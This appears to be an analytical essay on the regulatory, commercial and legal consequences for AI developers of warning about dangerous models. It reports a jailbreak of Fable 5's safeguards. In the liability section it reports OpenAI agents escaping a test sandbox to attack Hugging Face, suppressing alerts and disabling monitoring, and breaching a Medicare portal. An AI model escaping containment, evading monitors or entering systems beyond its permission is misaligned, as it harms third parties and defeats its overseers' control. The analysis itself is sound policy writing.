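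Many security experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. On 14 June dozens of security executives, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the control. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to the security news site SC Media. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos versions could turn such findings into complete automated attacks (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

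This defence was in tension with the April announcement, which had presented the model as exceptional. Anthropic reconciled the two by distinguishing the model from its safeguards. It still said that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model, but said that Fable 5 gave attackers no such advantage because the safeguards blocked the dangerous uses. That position is consistent, but it requires officials to trust safeguards that they had just heard somebody had bypassed.

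Anthropic later tested the claim in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with the report could repeat them.

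The control ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the control on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff and computing power to official testing, and report jailbreaks quickly. These commitments will outlast the restrictions. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

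### Did the warnings prepare the ground?

The Amazon report is too slight to explain such a severe response. If a small, cheap model could reproduce the attack, officials must have had other reasons to treat Fable 5 differently.

Some critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count of words published in 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. Words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up five in every 1,000 from Anthropic and 0.6 in every 1,000 from OpenAI. The count is suggestive but crude, because Anthropic's total would also include statements from its months-long public argument with the Pentagon about restrictions on military use.

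Better evidence comes from an administration official, who told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking ability, had been on public sale since April, and the government had left it alone. A jailbreak is also more alarming if the developer has spent two months explaining how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Bessent had led the government's response to Mythos since April, which made him the natural person for Jassy to call.

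But officials had other complaints. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it promptly cut off a global telecoms company when asked, and SK Telecom, which some reports named, denied any such links. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic's handling of the flaw had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

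The public warnings probably made the order more likely and harsher, because they led officials outside the intelligence agencies to see Mythos as in a class of its own, but the order probably didn't depend on them. The NSA knew the model first-hand, so it didn't need a public warning to worry about who could use it. If Anthropic had said nothing in April, it would still have had to tell the government about the model, and the dispute over foreign access could have gone the same way.

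### What the control cost

No one has published a measure of the sales Anthropic lost, but the earlier revenue figures allow a rough estimate. Fable 5 later accounted for about 11% of business spending on Anthropic in Ramp's data, and the company was earning about $5.4 billion a month. If Fable 5 had had that share of revenue from the start, nearly 19 days offline would have meant about $380 million in lost sales. The real loss was smaller to the extent that customers used Opus instead.

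Investors seemed calm. Anthropic's shares were not yet listed, but traders on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid could bet on the company's future value through a futures contract. The contract fell by about 4% within minutes of the news, to $1,627, but recovered to about $1,711 within days, while the control was still in force (Oninvest). A 4% fall in the May valuation of $965 billion would be $39 billion, a hundred times the estimated loss of sales, so traders must briefly have feared much more than a few weeks offline. This market was small and speculative, however.

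*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares FutureSearch's forecasts from before and after the order.

| Forecast | Before the control | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Median value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Low end of the 80% range | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |

FutureSearch attributes the small rise in the median to SpaceX's successful listing. The control mostly lowered the low end of the forecast, because an unresolved order could have delayed the share sale or frightened buyers. After Lutnick lifted the control, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgements, not measurements, but Anthropic listed in November, a few weeks earlier than the median forecast and at a higher valuation.

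The lasting harm to Anthropic is that investors now know the government can switch off its best product in an afternoon. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, said he expected Anthropic and the government to reconcile quickly and then clash again six weeks later.

### The Pentagon dispute

The government's other major action against Anthropic came from a contract dispute and had little to do with dangerous-capability announcements. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before. The designation barred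 military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The designation came weeks before the Mythos announcement, so the announcement cannot have caused it. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reported.

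The dispute still makes it hard to estimate how much the warnings harmed Anthropic. An administration that already distrusted the company may have reacted more harshly to the jailbreak than it would have to the same finding about another company's model. Sacks denied any connection, but the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, appeared to link the two matters when he responded to the June control by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic.

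The quarrel also shows that a developer can lose a customer by refusing its terms on safety grounds. The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Announcing a dangerous capability involves no such refusal, and in April doing so seemed to improve Anthropic's relations with the government. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models.

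### Restrictions on developers that warned less

Two weeks after the export control, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Officials had previewed the model, and a source told Axios that they stepped in because it had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI agreed, and the model's first customers had to get government clearance.

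OpenAI had written about risk and regulation an eighth as often as Anthropic, by the Financial Times' count, but that did not exempt it from regulation. The consequences were milder for OpenAI, which delayed a new product by a few weeks, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers had started using. OpenAI's quieter tone may have helped, but it had also been discussing the release with officials since before the June control, and it had no feud with the Pentagon.

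By the autumn the government was asking the same things of several developers. On 29 September companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

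It is unclear what prompted the accord. It followed OpenAI's declaration about Astra in August and the extinction warnings by Anthropic's staff in September, but the government had been working towards common rules since May. The deadlines apply to all six, regardless of how much each had said about danger.

### How regulation can help a developer

New rules cost a developer money, but they can cost its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit from this in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They argued that competitors whose costs rise will cut output or raise prices, which lets the firm charge more too. A large firm can therefore gain from a rule that raises its own costs, without driving anyone out of business, as long as the market price rises by more than those costs do.

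Suppose a developer sells 100 million tasks a year at $10 each and spends $8 to provide each one, for a yearly profit of $200 million. A new law then requires an audit that costs every company $50 million a year, whatever its size. The audit adds $0.50 per task to the developer's costs, but $2 per task to those of a smaller rival that sells 25 million. If the rival's higher costs push the market price up to $11 and the developer keeps its sales, the developer makes $2.50 a task, or $250 million a year. If the price rises only to $10.30, it makes $1.80 a task, or $180 million, so the law hurts the developer as well as the rival.

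The second result looks more likely in AI. Anthropic's main competitors are OpenAI and Google, which can spread the cost of an audit just as widely as Anthropic can. Chinese developers whose models anyone can download may escape American rules, and they hold prices down. An audit requirement would mostly burden small American developers, which take little business from Anthropic. Six large companies with safety staff and lawyers can also meet the accord's deadlines fairly cheaply, although Anthropic may have less left to do than some of the others because it already has large safety teams and outside testers.

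Developers can also gain by helping to write the rules. The draft order in May would have let the government hold a model for up to 90 days before other partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). When rivals catch up within a month or two, a limit of 30 days instead of 90 could let a developer sell its model while it is still ahead. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed this approach.

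Anthropic did something similar after the June control, when it began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it gives an attacker more capability than existing tools do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use, or is easy to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. If the government adopts the scale, Anthropic will have helped to write the test that officials apply to its own products. The criteria are still sensible, and a published scale would make it harder for officials to act against any developer over a minor finding.

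Finally, developers may accept mild rules to avoid severe ones. Sources at the leading companies told Axios in May that the companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". For example, if a licensing law would cost a developer $5 billion, and spending $100 million to join a voluntary scheme lowers the chance of that law from 10% to 5%, joining saves the developer $250 million on average, or $150 million after the cost of the scheme.

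The June order created only a voluntary scheme, but the Commerce Department then used another law to require a licence, so this strategy was less successful than it first looked. A voluntary scheme protects developers only if the government cannot use a harsher power instead. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the export control turned voluntary review into required oversight. One person familiar with the matter told Axios it was a "de-facto licensing regime".

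### Is Anthropic trying to capture its regulators?

In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, so the charge implies that Anthropic scares officials into adopting rules that suit it. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and investors in young companies have their own reasons to dislike rules that favour established ones.

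On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

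Anthropic's draft was comparatively undemanding. A company that wanted to shut out smaller rivals would ask for expensive requirements that only large firms could meet, so the draft counts against that version of Sacks's charge. It fits a different kind of self-interest better, because a weak federal law that replaced stricter state ones would reduce Anthropic's own costs, and the need to persuade a court would have made the June control very difficult to impose. Other large developers would also benefit, so the bill would not have given Anthropic much advantage over them.

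The bill was also close to Anthropic's public position. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law. But the safety advocates' complaint was reasonable, because "imminent" catastrophe is a demanding standard for a company that has warned of dangers which may take years to appear and which it says are difficult to test for.

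Anthropic's losses are harder to reconcile with regulatory capture. In 2026 the government blacklisted the company, told agencies to stop using its products and then forced its best model off the market. Anthropic had not captured the Trump administration, but a company can try to influence its regulators and fail. It might also have expected more from Congress, the states or a later president. The losses do show that frightening officials is a risky way to obtain favourable rules, because the developer cannot control how they respond.

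Anthropic replies that it wants rules for the whole industry, and in June it called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers. Amodei had answered Sacks more directly in October 2025. He pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but it doesn't explain why the company later asked Congress to override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part of its draft was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

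If anyone used the government to raise a rival's costs in June, it was Anthropic's competitors. Amazon sells other developers' models as well as its own, and Linthicum thought it would often see Anthropic as an enemy. But Amazon also owns a large stake in Anthropic, which accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter, so it stood to lose heavily from a lasting ban. Jassy also said that every developer's models worried him, which would be an unlikely remark from somebody trying to hurt only Anthropic. Nobody has shown that Amazon meant to cause the control. Still, any competitor can more easily bring such a complaint against a developer that has publicly called its own model dangerous, because officials already believe part of the complaint.

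### Costs that fall on one developer or on all of them

A restriction hurts a developer more when it applies to that developer alone, because customers can switch to competitors. The invented figures from the first section show how this affects the decision to warn. In that example, a warning earned a developer $1 billion from impressed customers, lost it $300 million to faster rivals, and made a government order five percentage points more likely.

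| Who the order covers | Cost of the order to the developer | Expected cost of warning | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer that warned | $20 billion | $1 billion | −$300 million |
| All leading developers | $8 billion | $400 million | +$300 million |

The second order costs less, $8 billion in this example, because customers have no unrestricted rival to switch to. This lower cost is enough to turn a loss into a gain. A developer should therefore be more willing to warn if it expects the government to regulate the whole industry than if it expects to be singled out.

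If four rival developers would also lose $8 billion each, the warning costs them an expected total of $1.6 billion, and they get none of the benefit. Developers will then issue more warnings than is best for the industry as a whole, although the public may welcome them. This gives rivals a reason to discredit one another's warnings, which may be part of why Altman dismissed Anthropic's as marketing.

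The June control imposed both kinds of cost. Anthropic alone lost sales, and its competitors could take its customers for nearly three weeks. But Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that OpenAI's valuation also depends on selling its best models around the world. Foreign buyers had just seen Washington cut off access to an American model overnight, and some European politicians called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Buyers who worry about another cutoff will be as wary of OpenAI as of Anthropic.

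By contrast, if one developer spends money and political capital persuading the government to choose moderate rules, every developer benefits, including those that contributed nothing, so each would rather leave the work to somebody else. Anthropic's staff and computing power for government testing are partly such a contribution, although the company committed them under pressure.

The GPT-5.6 case gave developers less reason to stay silent. If officials restrict any model that reaches Mythos's level, a developer with such a model will face the restriction whether or not it issues a warning, so the warning adds little regulatory burden. OpenAI made its declaration about Astra six weeks after the government's request. That timing fits the theory, since OpenAI by then had less to lose by speaking, but Astra was also more dangerous than its predecessors, and OpenAI's own rules required it to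 assess the danger.

The accord has moved the incentive further in the same direction, because all six companies must hire auditors whatever they announce. Anthropic still differs from the other five in one respect, because Lutnick can restore the controls on its models by letter, and none of the others is known to have received such a threat.

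## Is it legally riskier to warn or to stay silent?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and cited OpenAI's own warnings to show that it knew of the danger. Plaintiffs can therefore use a company's warnings as evidence against it years later. Silence is also legally risky, because companies must disclose some dangers, and lawyers can often find out what a company knew even if it never announced it.

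### The Hugging Face attack

The lawsuit grew out of a test that went wrong in July. OpenAI was running experimental models in a sandbox as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

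California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a fuller and more damaging account. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that during training and testing it deliberately removed safeguards that it builds into its public models. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. They took roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days.

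No court has ruled on these allegations, but OpenAI itself said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

One of California's two legal claims is public nuisance, which means something that harms or obstructs a considerable number of people at once, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. A court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) mentions power grids and hospitals among the systems the state fears for.

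The other claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement can be "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean it to. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once, but $2.5 billion if the court counted each of a million customers who read a misleading assurance. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for playing down the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading marketing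 communication as a separate violation.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other developers share the problem, OpenAI may have been as careful as was normal in its industry. Courts take that into account but do not treat it as a complete defence. However, if every developer had identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it, which could hurt its case.

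### How a warning becomes evidence

Foreseeability matters most in negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A company is usually not negligent if it could not have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost B is less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent:

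B < P × L

P is the chance of the harm without the precaution, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose $50 million of monitoring would prevent a $10 billion accident. If the chance of the accident is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 million, and a developer can reasonably skip the monitoring. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $200 million, and skipping it is negligent. A developer that has publicly put the chance at 2% will struggle to persuade a jury that it reasonably believed 0.1%, so its warning has raised the standard of care a court will expect.

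OpenAI's knowledge of the danger still matters even though California is not suing for negligence. In a 2017 case over lead paint, a California appeals court held manufacturers responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. California Attorney General Bonta makes a similar argument, writing that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade" and calling the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

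General warnings only weakly support that argument. A company can expect criminals to use AI for hacking without expecting its own test environment to leak. Signs of earlier escapes, if OpenAI had them, would be much stronger evidence because they concern the same failure. Some of the other statements Bonta cites came too late to show what OpenAI foresaw in July. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Those reports are better evidence that the danger continues, which helps Bonta argue for a court order.

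The rules of evidence also favour whoever is suing. Courts generally do not accept a statement made outside court as proof that it is true, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but they make an exception when one side uses the other side's own words against it. California can therefore quote OpenAI's blog posts against it, while OpenAI cannot simply offer the same posts as proof that it was careful. California law does stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them, but that rule generally does not cover what a company writes about the accident.

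Silence would not necessarily have kept OpenAI's knowledge secret. In a lawsuit, each side can usually force the other to hand over relevant documents and have its staff answer questions under oath. Fortune (2025) reported on seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the state's Attorney General alleged that the company had disregarded repeated warnings from internal and outside experts while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. In all these lawsuits, the plaintiffs' main evidence of knowledge is the warnings OpenAI received rather than its public announcements.

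Developers that warn less have also been sued. In November Public Citizen and three other campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote the companies' predictions of catastrophe and comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Their evidence against Anthropic includes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Against Meta they quote a much milder remark by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". Meta's caution may still help it in court.

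Bonta's choice of defendant is also evidence against a simple link between warning and being sued. California sued only OpenAI, although Anthropic had warned more and its models had also broken into other organisations' systems. The scale of the Hugging Face attack probably explains much of the difference, and OpenAI's response to the investigation may also have contributed. Bonta subpoenaed the company on 30 September and accuses it of replying with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

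### Whom a warning protects

Companies can also be liable for failing to warn. A manufacturer generally has to tell users about dangers that it knows or should know about and that users would not recognise themselves. A good warning lets users protect themselves and makes it harder for them to claim that the company didn't tell them about the danger.

A warning does much less for people who don't use the product. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's experimental models, so it could not have avoided the attack by reading the instructions. A public announcement might have led it to repair its software sooner, but it could not have known which flaw OpenAI's agents would find. A warning also doesn't usually excuse a dangerous design if the company could reasonably have built a safer one.

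Some plaintiffs want developers to warn about particular users. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who carried out a school shooting there (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). In another case, a woman alleges that OpenAI ignored several warnings that her former partner was dangerous while ChatGPT deepened his delusions about her (*OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, eWEEK, 2026). The closest precedent is a 1976 decision by California's supreme court that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens somebody may have to protect that person. Judges might not extend it to a company with hundreds of millions of users. If they do, OpenAI could not meet the duty by announcing that its models are generally dangerous, because the potential victim needs to know about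 a specific threat.

### Danger claims and safety claims

"Our model is dangerous" and "our safeguards are adequate" expose a developer to different legal risks.

| Statement | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is dangerous" | Plaintiffs can use it to show that the developer knew of the danger | Investors or customers may claim that it exaggerated what the model can do |
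| "Our safeguards are adequate" | The developer can show that it took care | Officials can sue for deception, even if nobody has been hurt |

A true warning rarely breaks the law by itself, so plaintiffs who use one against the developer usually have to prove that something else went wrong, such as a missing precaution. A false assurance that a model is safe can itself break the law. An assurance is also easier to disprove than a warning, because one serious failure can be enough, whereas a model may be dangerous for years without hurting anyone.

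OpenAI's warnings and assurances together help Bonta argue that the company knew it needed strong safeguards and told the public it had them. He also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. The framework is voluntary, but customers may rely on a company's rules once it publishes them.

Past safety promises can also create legal risk. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff argues that OpenAI's products are defective partly because it removed safety measures it had once considered essential. If courts accept that argument, developers will face more legal risk when they drop a safeguard they have announced, even one that is no longer necessary, so their lawyers might advise them to promise less.

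Precise descriptions of a risk are legally safer than general assurances. Suppose OpenAI had told the public that it removes some safeguards while testing experimental models, and that its sandbox might not contain them. That would have alarmed people, and some might have demanded that OpenAI stop the testing, but Bonta would have had a weaker claim that OpenAI misled them. He could still have argued that the testing was a nuisance, because disclosing a danger does not make it lawful to expose others to it.

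### When does warning reduce expected liability?

A developer's expected liability from an accident has three parts:

Expected liability = H × C × D

H is the chance of harm, C is the chance that a court then holds the developer responsible, and D is the damages the developer would have to pay.

Suppose harm from the capability would lead to $10 billion in damages. If the developer stays silent, the chance of harm is 2% and the chance that a court holds the developer responsible for it is 30%, so its expected liability is 0.02 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $60 million. If it warns, plaintiffs can use the warning to show that it knew of the danger, and the chance that it is held responsible doubles to 60%. Warning then lowers its expected liability only if it cuts the chance of harm to below 1%.

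| Chance of harm after the warning | Expected liability if it warns | Change from staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $120 million | +$60 million |
| 1.5% | $90 million | +$30 million |
| 1% | $60 million | None |
| 0.5% | $30 million | −$30 million |

Warning lowers a developer's expected liability only if the precautions it prompts reduce the chance of harm by a larger factor than the warning raises the chance that a court holds the developer responsible. If the warning doubles the chance of being held responsible but halves the chance of harm, the developer breaks even. If precautions cut the chance of harm by a fifth, the chance of being held responsible can rise only from 30% to 37.5% before the developer is worse off. The precautions may be the developer's own or other people's, such as the repairs that Project Glasswing's members made to their software.

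This calculation understates the cost of silence because it assumes that a silent developer's knowledge stays hidden. Suppose plaintiffs have a 70% chance of finding internal test results after an accident, and a court holds the developer responsible 60% of the time if the results are found and 20% of the time if they are not. The average is 48%, which gives silence an expected cost of $96 million. Warning is then cheaper if it reduces the chance of harm from 2% to below 1.6%.

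Concealment can also increase the damages. In private lawsuits, California juries may award extra damages to punish a company that consciously disregarded other people's safety. If such an award doubled the bill when plaintiffs found test results the developer had hidden, silence would cost $180 million on average, compared with $120 million for a warning that prevented no harm. But a jury could also punish a developer that warned of a danger and then did nothing about it. If that doubled the bill, the warning would cost $240 million.

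A developer that warns of a danger and acts on its warning is usually in a better legal position than one that hides a danger people are likely to discover. Warning without taking precautions can be the riskiest choice. Silence seems least risky when nobody outside would ever learn what the developer knew, but such secrecy has become harder to rely on. More than two dozen people talked to Axios about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

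### When disclosure is compulsory

These calculations assume that a developer may stay silent, but large developers have had less freedom to do so since the start of 2026. California's advanced AI law, SB 53, requires them to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to send the state quarterly summaries (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models impose related duties, and all three require developers to report serious incidents to officials.

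| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

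The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they are obeying the AI Act, but the act itself requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's largest fine would be about $1.1 billion for a developer with annual revenue of $37 billion, roughly what Anthropic took in over the year before its listing. The American penalties are much smaller.

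These laws also leave large gaps. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack that only damaged another company's computers might not qualify, which may be one reason Bonta turned to older laws. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about their internal use of models, so a developer can comply without telling the public much.

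SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The ban makes careless reassurance riskier. It could also apply to an exaggerated warning, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the developer had no reasonable basis for worry.

Securities law can make silence far more expensive than a warning. Public companies in the US must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In ordinary trading, shareholders usually cannot sue over pure silence, but they can sue over half-truths, which are statements that omit facts needed to make them accurate. The rule is stricter when a company sells shares to the public. If its S-1, the registration form for the sale, omits an important fact that the law requires, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead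 them.

If Anthropic had left out a required fact and the roughly 980 million shares it sold had then fallen $10 below their sale price, buyers could have claimed up to $9.8 billion. The company could have reduced that sum by showing that other news caused part of the fall. Such a large potential claim still gives a developer a strong reason to describe dangers before it goes public, especially accidents that have already happened. Courts have allowed shareholders to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true.

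Still, many companies' filings do not cover the harm their AI later causes. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to democratic processes. This is consistent with the law's purpose of protecting investors. A developer has no duty to tell its shareholders about a danger it poses to strangers unless that danger might also cost the shareholders money. Lawsuits like Bonta's may therefore lead to more disclosure by making such dangers expensive for the developer.

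Disclosing a risk may also reduce the harm to a company when something goes wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk. Investors may have already taken the risk into account, in which case the warning made the loss come earlier but did not make it smaller. Companies that disclose more may also differ in other ways, such as being larger.

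### When delay becomes the offence

Officials can object more to a late disclosure than to the accident itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal holding data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn about it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

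In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. Fortune reported in October that the police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite both incidents in the first numbered paragraph of their complaint.

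Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Axios reported that the Trump administration's AI task force responded by ordering the whole industry to notify it immediately of such incidents and fix them. Officials described Anthropic's use of government systems as "fraudulent". The task force was therefore reacting to the models' actions as well as the delay, but its order was mainly about speed.

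"Delay" can mean that a company failed to notice an incident or that it noticed and kept quiet. The police complained about both. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a careless company more time. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, so a developer that notices an incident after one day has to report it by day 16, while one that notices after 60 days has until day 75. Officials can offset this advantage only by also penalising poor monitoring, which is part of what Bonta is trying to do.

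Punishing disclosure too harshly may lead other developers to count accidents less carefully, since a developer that searches its records will find more accidents than one that does not. OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, and he put the number in his complaint and repeated it in his public statement. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of those incidents, and 15 states had already joined forces to demand more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Partial disclosure may have hurt OpenAI more than either full disclosure or none, because officials could tell from it how much they had not seen.

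Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details privately to regulators and trusted outside experts. That would keep useful information from competitors and attackers, but it offers less protection from lawsuits, since a regulator may be able to bring a public lawsuit over a danger it learned about this way. Developers would have more reason to be candid if the law barred using prompt reports to increase their penalties but left them liable for the harm itself.

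### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, and on 14 October it sent each company more than 50 pages of demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, according to Axios. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

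Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The disclosure so cannot have started the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to ask about. The FTC has not published its reasons. The companies' general warnings could have contributed, but so could complaints about chatbots harming children.

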